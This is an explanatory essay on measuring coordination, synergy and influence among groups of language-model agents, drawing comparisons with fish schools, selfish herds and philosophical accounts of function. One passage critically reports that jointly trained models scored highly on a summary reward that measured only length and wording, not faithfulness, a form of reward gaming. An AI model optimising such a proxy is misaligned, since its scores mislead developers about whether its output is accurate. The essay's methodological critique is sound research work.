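A common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). If two agents always give the same answer, each answer provides as much information about Y as both together, so redundancy accounts for all the information and synergy is zero. Riedl and Rosas conclude more generally that perfectly synchronized or cloned parts can provide only redundancy. This applies to agents with identical outputs, whatever their weights. Copies of one model with different histories or random draws can answer differently, so they can carry synergy.

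Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for coordination in groups of ten copies of GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses must add up to a hidden target. The program then reports to every agent whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents send no messages, never see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are. Riedl (2026), a web summary, gives the example of a target of 55. If everyone guesses 5, the sum is 50, and if everyone guesses 6, it is 60, so agents that all behave alike swing between the two sums forever.

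Riedl compared three prompts, with 200 groups for each. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt adds an invented biography, different for each agent. The third prompt keeps the biography and also asks agents to think about what others might guess and to complement them. The share of groups that found the target did not differ significantly between the prompts.

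His main criterion asks whether the group as a whole predicts its own future better than its members do separately:

S = I(V_t; V_t+1) − Σ_k I(X_k,t; V_t+1).

Here V is the group's error (the sum minus the target) and X_k is agent k's guess minus an equal share of the target, each reduced to two levels. A positive S indicates synergy, but a negative S doesn't rule it out, because S subtracts redundant information once for every member that carries it. If ten identical agents alternated between guessing too high and too low, each agent's guess would perfectly predict the next error, giving S = 1 − 10 = −9 bits.

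A separate measure computes, for each pair of agents, how much information about the pair's next guesses is synergistic, meaning it is available only from both agents' current guesses together. Another computes how much information three agents together provide about the group's next error. The table gives one-sided p-values for tests of whether each quantity is larger than in shuffled data.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona and "think about others" |
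|---|---|---|---|
| Main criterion, S | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Pair synergy, linear time trend removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pair synergy, binary-search baseline removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| What three agents reveal about the next error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The two rows on pair synergy come from a robustness check that uses three levels per guess. With two levels and the time trend removed, the third prompt gave p = 0.099. The evidence for S comes from all 600 groups combined. When the groups were tested one by one, about 3.5% had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

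### What the shuffles leave in

Riedl concludes that the groups are more than collections of separate agents by comparing the real data with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among agents within each round. This keeps each round's sum the same but breaks up any agent's lasting habits, such as always guessing low. The real data will therefore score higher than the shuffled data whenever agents have such habits, even if they never interact.

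The paper describes the other shuffle in two ways. According to the main text, it shifts records in time, which preserves each agent's own dynamics but removes the alignment between agents. All ten agents read "too high" and lower their guesses in the same round, so shifting the records would also misalign their reactions to this shared feedback. The real data would then show more structure than the shifted data even if every agent simply followed the feedback.

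According to the appendix, the shuffle moves blocks of two rounds for all agents together. This keeps simultaneous reactions intact but cuts up each agent's own sequence of guesses, which can affect the pair measure because of how it defines redundancy. If two isolated agents each repeat their previous state 90% of the time, each agent's state gives 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next state. Under the definition, these equal amounts count as the same information, although one concerns the first agent and the other the second. The measure therefore includes 0.53 bits of redundancy and another 0.53 bits of synergy, so that the parts add up to the total. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that this definition can yield redundancy between unrelated sources. Cutting the record into blocks of two breaks about half the repetitions, so these isolated agents would also score higher on the original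 record than on the shuffled ones.

The same effect may have contributed to the results for Qwen3, one of four other models Riedl tested. Its agents got stuck in reasoning loops, so he added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept re-evaluating it. Among the four models, the evidence of pair synergy was then strongest for Qwen3.

Riedl uses an additional baseline to remove the agents' shared response to feedback. He simulates an agent that performs the binary search mechanically, and subtracts its behaviour from the data before testing. Groups of these simulated agents generally oscillate and fail. The subtraction removes the shared response to the extent that the language models react as the mechanical agent does. If all ten copies share some other habit, such as rounding down or moving less than halfway, it stays in the data and may still look like coordination.

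With this baseline, only the "think about others" groups show pair synergy. When a linear time trend is removed instead, only the other two conditions show it. Riedl prefers the first result and attributes the third prompt's high p-value under the time-trend correction to sparse data. The binary-search baseline addresses the more serious alternative explanation, but a p-value of 0.025 in one of many analyses, with the opposite pattern in another, is weak evidence of synergy. The last row of the table is much stronger evidence that the third prompt made the groups more predictable. But a third agent added almost no information beyond the best pair, and Riedl describes these groups as aligned to a common signal.

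Riedl and Rosas advise researchers to rule out shared cues, and warn that synergy in recorded data does not by itself show a causal effect. Riedl assigned the prompts at random, so the differences between conditions are effects of the prompts. Random assignment does not establish whether those effects involve influence between agents, which can affect each other only by changing the feedback. One could test this by giving a group feedback recorded from another group with the same target. Its members would still react to shared cues, but their guesses would no longer affect the feedback anyone read, so any remaining synergy could not come from influence between them.

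### Deleting or replacing one message

With text agents, a researcher can test influence more directly than any of these statistics allow, by restoring the receiver's exact context, changing one message and sampling the response again. Using the logs of El and colleagues, for example, a researcher could take agent 12's prompt from round 4 and sample its vote many times with agent 7's message and many times without it, keeping everything else the same. The difference in how often agent 12 votes a given way estimates the message's effect on that vote.

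The number of samples needed depends on how strongly the agent already leans toward one vote. If a message raises the probability of a vote from 0.50 to 0.73, five samples of each version are too few, because the difference between them has a standard error of 0.30. With a hundred of each, the standard error is 0.07. If the message raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.98, an 80% chance of detecting the effect requires about 600 samples of each. When the weights are public and the vote is a single word given without reasoning, sampling is unnecessary because the model's output contains the probability.

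Deleting a message removes its content, but it also shortens the prompt and leaves the agent with one fewer source. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) separates the effect of the content from these other effects for agents that pass each other internal states instead of text. It compares the receiver's accuracy with no message, with the sender's message for the current problem, and with the sender's message for a different problem.

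| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Real message instead of none | Other problem's message instead of none | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, school mathematics | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B, competition mathematics | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |

More than half of the 15-point gain in the last row remained when the message was about some other problem, so deleting messages alone would overstate the effect of the sender's work on the problem. In the first row, deletion alone would suggest that the channel did almost nothing. The samples on school mathematics were small (100 problems for the 4B model and 60 for the 8B), and the figures for the 8B model are less certain.

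Zhang and Emu also replace the message with one that the receiver generates for itself using the same amount of computation. This matters for copies of one model, because a copy may be able to work out for itself anything a teammate tells it.

For ordinary text, Shen and colleagues (2025) altered agents' outputs and measured how errors and insights spread through different networks. In El and colleagues' groups, a good replacement for an agent's message would be the message from the agent in the same position in another run on the same question. It has a similar length and topic, and the researcher can choose whether it argues for the same side as the original.

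Deleting messages one at a time can underestimate their joint effect. Under the simple rule with an influence strength of 1, an undecided agent with three friendly neighbours at +1 votes +1 with probability 0.95. Deleting one of the three messages lowers this probability by 7 percentage points, but deleting all three lowers it by 45, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. Copies of a model often send the same argument, which makes their effects more likely to overlap. Researchers should therefore also delete messages in groups.

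Replaying a single vote measures only a message's immediate effect. To find out whether the message changed the outcome of a run, one has to continue the run from that point many times with the message and many times without it. When El and colleagues repeated the same set-up without changing anything, the runs often ended differently, so a different ending in one altered run is no evidence that the message mattered.

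### Different answers at temperature zero

Runs need repeating even at a sampling temperature of zero, when the program always picks the token with the highest score, because the same prompt can still produce different text on a shared server. A model computes each score by adding thousands of numbers, and the computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions matters. For example, in one 16-bit number format that many models use, 256 + 1 rounds to 256, so (256 + 1) + 1 equals 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) equals 258.

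Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change how the chips divide and order these sums. The scores for a prompt then depend very slightly on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't affect the output, but if two tokens are almost tied, it may change which one is chosen, and all later text builds on that token. An agent's answer could change after a deletion for this reason alone.

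The remedy is to replay the unaltered prompt as often as the altered one, alternating between them so that both run under the same server conditions. Researchers who run the model themselves can also fix the batch size and the software. Even perfectly repeatable answers at temperature zero are a crude measure of influence, because they show only whether a message changed the top answer. Raising the probability of "yes" from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the top answer, but the much larger rise from 0.55 to 0.90 does not.

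### Accounts that resemble those they follow

Outsiders can't replay a public platform, so they have to rely on what the accounts post. Chirper.ai is a social network like X whose users are all AI agents. People write a short backstory for each agent, and the platform runs the agent. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million posts that about 32,000 of these agents made over a year, using embeddings to measure how similar the posts were.

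Agents that follow each other post similar things, which could be because they influence each other or because they choose to follow accounts like themselves. Hashemi and Macy find evidence that agents choose similar accounts. On average, an agent was 1.91 times as similar to the agents it followed as to those it did not. However, they define an agent's embedding as an average over its posts, without excluding those written after the follow, so some of this similarity may have developed later.

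They also find that connected agents, including those without a backstory, grew more alike the longer they were connected, about sixfold in a year. They call this "consistent with social influence", and the evidence supports no stronger claim. Agents can unfollow each other, so connections that last a year may be unusual. Suppose half of all connections join agents with a similarity of 0.1 and the other half join agents with 0.5. If the first half dissolve, the average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 without any agent changing what it posts. Two agents with a shared interest may also follow each other and later take up the same new topic separately, much as A and B reported the same coin. And if all agents on the platform were becoming more alike, connected ones would be too. Comparing them with unconnected pairs over the same months would detect this last possibility but not the other two.

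Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri (2026), in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, try to separate agents' choice of connections from influence between connected agents on the same platform. Each week, a language model scored each agent's posts from 0 (masculine-coded language) to 100 (feminine-coded language). In the first eight weeks, a difference of one standard deviation between two agents' scores lowered the odds of a new connection by 17.5%. This preference for similar agents then faded and weakly reversed between weeks 17 and 32.

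To estimate influence, they fitted the weekly change in agent i's score to

ΔX_i,t = φ X_i,t−1 + γ F_i,t−1 + α_i + τ_t + error,

where F is the average score of the agents that i follows, α_i absorbs lasting differences between agents and τ_t absorbs anything that affects all agents in week t. A positive γ means that agents moved towards those they follow. It was near zero or insignificant early on, and positive and significant between weeks 33 and 48.

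This is better evidence than growing similarity because a permanent shared interest or a platform-wide trend can't produce it, though a changing cause that only some agents share still could. The platform ran its agents on a pool of different models and, as Fadaei and colleagues report, switched between model variants around July 2023. If agents on the same model tend to follow each other, an update to that model would shift their language together, and τ_t would not account for the shift because agents on other models would be unaffected. The posts do not show which model wrote them. The platform's operator could distinguish influence from a shared cause by randomly hiding some posts from each agent's feed and comparing what the agent writes after seeing a post with what it writes when the post is hidden.

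## Evolutionary function and what can stand in for it

When biologists say what a behaviour is for, they usually mean an effect that helped the animals' ancestors survive or reproduce. Even if movement recordings show that one group member influences another, they are not enough to establish what that influence is for. Biologists also need to know whether the behaviour affects survival, whether offspring inherit it, and whether it spread in the past because of that effect.

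### Real predators and simulated prey

In a real school, fish that align well with their neighbours may also be healthier or quicker to notice a predator, so a low attack rate does not show that alignment protects them. Ioannou, Guttal and Couzin (2012) removed such differences in *Predatory Fish Select for Coordinated Collective Motion in Virtual Prey* by letting real fish hunt simulated prey. The prey varied in how strongly they approached near neighbours and matched their direction of travel. Prey that did both tended to form mobile, coordinated groups, and the predators rarely attacked them.

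The simulated prey could not detect the predators, so early warning and coordinated escape cannot explain the result. The predators' choice of targets was enough to favour coordinated movement. The result shows that such movement could evolve under predation, but not that it evolved for this reason in any living species. *Behavioural response of prey to repeated attacks by non-coordinating predators* says only that the experiment and a related simulation "hint at" a link between predation and the evolution of collective motion.

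### Frogs around a pond

A behaviour can also spread because it helps individuals at the expense of their neighbours. W. D. Hamilton made this argument in *Geometry for the Selfish Herd* (1971). Its opening sentences, quoted in Science 2.0's *wd hamilton selfish herds and other biological oddities*, reject the view that animals evolved to gather because gathering benefits the population or species. Minasandra (2020) notes that Hamilton leaves out most of the mathematics, but his example of frogs and a snake is easy to work through.

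Suppose four frogs sit evenly spaced around a pond with a 12-metre rim. A snake surfaces at a random point on the rim and eats the nearest frog. Each frog is nearest along 3 metres of rim, so each has a 25% risk. One frog then jumps to the middle of the gap between two others. It is now nearest along only 1.5 metres, which halves its risk to 12.5%, while the average risk of the other three rises to 29%. If every frog keeps looking for a narrower gap, they end up in a heap, even though this doesn't reduce the number of frogs eaten.

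On open ground, the stretch of rim becomes an area called the domain of danger, which contains all the points closer to one animal than to any other. According to *Dynamics and risk sharing in groups of selfish individuals*, risk in Hamilton's model is proportional to this area, so animals that each try to shrink their own area form dense groups. *Both prey and predator features predict the individual predation risk* found that predators more often targeted fish with larger domains of danger and fish less aligned with their neighbours. But fish near the centre were at greater risk than those at the edge, so the middle of a group is not always safer.

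Some groups protect their members on average. *Aerial attack strategies of hawks hunting bats* distinguishes grouping that shifts predation onto other animals from grouping that makes predators less efficient. If predators attack a group of ten twice as often as a single animal and catch one animal per attack, each member's risk is a fifth of a lone animal's. A group could have the same density and polarization whether grouping reduces the number of deaths or only changes which animals die.

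Selfish competition can produce collective motion that leaves animals more exposed. *Collective Motion as an Ultimate Effect in Crowded Selfish Herds* (Yang and Schmickl, 2019) simulated prey on a grid where no two could occupy the same cell. In each generation, offspring of the better-covered animals replaced the least-covered animals. After 200 generations, the prey stood in large, still herds, where the inner animals had seven or eight neighbours. Animals at the border could not push in, so they evolved to leave exposed positions, which exposed the animals behind them. By generation 1,000, the herds were long and drifting, and most animals had only about two neighbours.

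Selection for cover can produce either moving or stationary herds, depending on whether the prey can squeeze past each other. When an animal at the border could swap places with an inner one at least half the time, only stationary herds were stable.

### Adaptations of groups and of their members

In *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), George Williams distinguished adaptations from fortuitous benefits. Earthworms improve the soil, but their digestive systems evolved to feed the worms, so the better soil is a fortuitous benefit. Similarly, if each deer in a herd is fast because predators caught slower deer, the herd's speed is a by-product of adaptations in its members. It would be a group adaptation if faster herds had left more descendant herds because of their speed.

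Insect colonies are better candidates for group adaptations than flocks of unrelated birds. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour* (1964), Hamilton showed how selection can favour benefits to relatives who are likely to carry the same gene. If each relative has a one-half chance of carrying the gene, it can spread even if its bearer has one fewer offspring, as long as it helps those relatives raise more than two extra. Most worker ants and honeybees have few or no offspring of their own, so they pass on their genes mainly through the success of the colony. A starling raises its own young and can gain from behaviour that harms the rest of the flock.

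Copies of one model are more alike than the members of a colony, but this does not give them a shared reproductive interest. A colony that forages well can leave more daughter colonies, but a good decision by a group of 32 agents does not lead to more copies of their model unless a developer uses the group's results to decide which model to train further or deploy.

A group may also perform best at a level of order that selection on its members does not favour. Klamser and Romanczuk (2021), in *Collective predator evasion*, tested the idea that animal groups evolve towards the critical point between order and disorder because they respond most strongly to disturbances there. In their simulations of 400 prey, susceptibility peaked at that point and the predator caught the fewest prey there. This suggests, but does not establish, that responsiveness protected the prey.

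To check this, they repeated each attack on an identical school that did not flee. The share of prey saved by fleeing kept rising with alignment strength and had no peak at the critical point. The low losses at the critical point therefore came from how the prey were spaced rather than how well they responded.

Klamser and Romanczuk then let alignment strength evolve, with an individual's fitness depending on how often it died. The group as a whole did best near the critical point, at a strength of about 0.9, but selection took the prey to about 4.4 whether they started at 0, 5 or 10. The researchers conclude that selection on individuals generally can't tune groups of unrelated animals to the critical point. They consider such tuning more plausible in colonies of closely related insects.

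### Selected effects and causal roles

Philosophers disagree about whether a function depends on history. In *Functions* (1973), Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Ruth Millikan developed a related account in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), in which a trait's function is whatever earlier copies of it did that led them to be reproduced. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping sound, but their function is to pump, because pumping is why animals with hearts survived. On this selected-effects account, a diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping.

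Robert Cummins's *Functional Analysis* (1975) defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the system that contains it, whatever the part's history. Researchers can study such causal roles by experiment. The definition fits how physiologists work, since they knew that hearts pump blood long before anyone knew about natural selection. The usual objection is that it allows too many functions. The heart's sound contributes to a doctor's ability to diagnose disease, but few biologists would say that hearts thump for that purpose. Cummins's account also has more difficulty explaining what makes a diseased heart defective, because the heart no longer makes the contribution that would define its function.

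Researchers can calculate polarization, rotation, susceptibility, correlation length and transfer entropy without an account of evolutionary function or of what stands in for it. Whether they need such an account depends on what they claim about the results.

| Claim about a school of fish | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Its polarization is 0.9 | The members' directions |
| Alignment reduces its losses to predators | Attacks on schools that differ only in alignment |
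| It swam in the wrong direction | A standard for the right direction, such as the location of food |
| Its level of alignment is optimal | A quantity to maximize, for the school or for each fish |
| Its fish align because this protected their ancestors | Evidence of past selection |

An experimenter can set a standard for "accuracy" and "error" by putting food at one end of a tank, without knowing anything about the fish's evolution. Judging whether the fish made a mistake by their own standard is harder. For example, a flock of birds may take off when there is no hawk. If an unnecessary flight uses one unit of energy and failing to flee from a hawk does as much harm as losing 1,000 units, taking off is the better choice whenever the probability of a hawk exceeds 0.1%. The flock could take off hundreds of times for every real hawk and still be following the best policy, even though scoring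 each flight as right or wrong would make it look very inaccurate.

The same applies to agents. Neither option was correct in the groups De Marzo and colleagues studied, so a lone dissenter was wrong only by the researchers' standard, which was unanimity.

### Purposes, scores and training objectives

Groups of AI agents have no evolutionary history, but a designer's purpose can satisfy Wright's definition of function. If a programmer adds a hub so that news travels faster, that effect explains why the hub is there. Two agents that copy each other at the same time can end up swapping answers endlessly, but that behaviour has no function of this kind because nobody chose it. A Moltbook post depends on choices by the company that trained the model, the platform's operator and the account's owner, whose purposes may conflict.

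A task score sets a standard of success, so a researcher can test the causal role of one feature of the group by changing it and seeing whether the score changes. Ilami and Heydari did this with observation links and found that a network's contribution depends on the game. Riedl compared synergy with success in the guessing game, which also addresses a causal role, but a correlation there would be weaker evidence than an experiment. Neither result explains why a pattern exists, because a pattern that raises a group's score can arise by accident.

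The training objective is the closest counterpart to natural selection. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve a score, so behaviours that improved the score tend to persist for that reason. But developers usually score the outputs of a single model. *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most language models learn separately and are not optimized to coordinate. Training shaped how each of these models responds to its recent history. When a group of them settles on a shared name in a naming game, that convention is a by-product, like the speed of Williams's herd.

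### Two models trained on one reward

Liu and colleagues trained pairs of models together, which makes their study a useful exception. Each model had its own weights, but both received the same reward for their combined output. The training program has the pair attempt a task several times and compares each attempt with the average. With G attempts, if R_g is the total reward for attempt g, its advantage is

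A_g = R_g − (1/G) Σ_h R_h.

Suppose four attempts receive rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the first attempt has an advantage of +0.4 and the last has −0.4. Training makes both models' responses in the first attempt more likely and both responses in the last less likely, even if only one model was responsible for the result. Neither model can increase its own reward by reducing its partner's, so in this respect the pair is more like an insect colony than a flock.

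In one experiment, a helper model wrote an auxiliary Python function while another model wrote the main function, and the two did not communicate. The table gives the percentage of tests that the resulting programs passed. The second set of problems contains only tasks that two programmers could sensibly divide.

| | HumanEval, a standard test set | Problems suited to teamwork |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 7 billion weights | 64.8 | 63.4 |
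| The same model, trained on the task | 65.6 | 66.7 |
| Two untrained models with 3 billion weights each | 42.5 | 40.1 |
| Two jointly trained models, one turn | 61.6 | 71.2 |
| Two jointly trained models, several turns | 68.4 | 75.0 |

Splitting the work between untrained models clearly hurt performance. Joint training recovered most of the loss on the standard problems, and the trained pair did better than the single model on problems suited to teamwork. The several-turn version also received error reports between turns, so the one-turn version is the fairer comparison.

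The pair's cooperation score on the standard problems rose from 22.7% for untrained models to 83.4% after one-turn training. But the reward included a bonus whenever the main function properly used the helper's function. The increase shows that training can produce cooperation when it is rewarded, but does not show that cooperation emerges from a shared interest in passing tests.

Joint training restores a selected function in Wright's sense. The trained helper writes functions that its partner can use because doing so raised the pair's reward in earlier attempts. A helper function that the partner can't call therefore fails by the standard used to train the pair. It is less clear whether this also meets Millikan's definition, which depends on traits being copied from ancestors, because training gradually changed a single pair of models.

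Training can also select for a different function from the one its designers intended. Liu and colleagues trained another pair to write a short and a long summary of the same Reddit post. The reward depended on the summaries' lengths, the overlap in their vocabulary and the number of transition words such as "however". The trained pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for a single larger model. None of these criteria measured whether the summaries were faithful to the post, so training selected for pairs of texts with the right lengths and wording, and the score is not evidence that the summaries were accurate.

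Even a jointly trained pair may owe its success to general skills in each model. One could test this by combining the main model from one training run with the helper from another. If the mixed pairs did worse than the original ones, the original partners had adapted to each other. If they did equally well, each model had probably learned to write code that works with any partner's, and the pair's success would come from individual skill, just as a herd of fast deer is fast because each deer is.

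### Teams against independent attempts

Whether communication improves agents' results has to be tested, even when a designer included it for that purpose. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) compared communicating teams with agents working alone on 11 optimization tasks, such as packing circles into a square or finding a short route through 100 cities. All set-ups had the same limits on tokens, time and scoring attempts. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind current ones, so the comparisons are more useful than the exact scores.

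The researchers converted every result to a score Q from 0, for a trivial solution, to 1, for the best known one. They then calculated two differences for each team:

gain over one agent = Q(team) − Q(best single-agent method),

gain from interaction = Q(team) − Q(the same agents working separately).

The first difference shows whether a team is worth using. The second isolates the effect of communication, much as Klamser and Romanczuk isolated the effect of fleeing by simulating the same school without it. A team can gain from interaction and still do worse than the best single-agent method.

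No team beat the best single-agent method on average. This comparison is somewhat biased against the teams, because the researchers chose the best of three single-agent methods separately for each task. With only five runs per method, the chosen method will sometimes have scored best by luck. Still, the result doesn't support the assumption that a team does better than one agent with the same budget.

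The effect of interaction seemed to depend on whether the team mixed models. In a chain, each agent revises the previous agent's solution. In a review loop, one agent solves the task, another criticizes the solution and a third improves it. In a debate, two agents exchange criticism and another merges their solutions. All three slightly helped teams made of copies of one model but hurt mixed teams, a loss that Ann and colleagues call the interaction tax. They argue that different models find different kinds of solution, and that this variety disappears when agents read each other's complete answers. In the fourth set-up in the table, agents write separate proposals and another agent combines them.

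One task, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, strongly affects these averages. The last two columns show the averages without that task, recalculated from the paper's results for each task.

| Average gain from interaction | Copies, 8 tasks | Mixed models, 8 tasks | Copies, without Erdős | Mixed models, without Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | +0.051 | −0.024 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Review loop | +0.044 | −0.035 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
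| Debate | +0.012 | −0.078 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| Separate proposals, then combined | +0.012 | +0.016 | 0.00 | +0.01 |

Without the Erdős task, the gains for copies disappear, and only debate still substantially hurts mixed teams. Ann and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of mixing models also depends on this task, falling from 0.188 to 0.014 when they leave it out. On the Erdős task, GPT-4o answered with the same trivial constant in every single-attempt run, and this constant scored better than most of the other models' answers. A mixed team therefore gained much of its advantage from including one model with a good default answer.

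The evidence that reading complete solutions makes agents converge is also mixed. The paper reports that the average distance between solutions fell from 0.315 to 0.229 after interaction. But its appendix shows that these figures come from the set-up with separate proposals, before and after an agent combined them, which Ann and colleagues credit with avoiding the problem. For debate, the distance was 0.312. Another analysis found that solutions in mixed debates changed much less between later steps than between earlier ones. That measures how fast solutions change, so the agents may have settled on their answers without becoming more alike.

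Whether communication helps also depends on how easily agents can find and fix each other's mistakes. In one task, agents had to choose items without exceeding a weight limit. Mixed debates produced a valid solution in ten of ten runs, and debates between copies in two of ten. An agent can detect an overweight selection by adding up the weights and fix it by removing an item. In the other task, agents had to choose numbers from 1 to 100 so that no three were evenly spaced, as 3, 7 and 11 are. Mixed debates never produced a valid solution, while debates between copies produced one in six of ten runs. An agent has to search many combinations of three numbers to find a violation, and may recommend a change that creates another.
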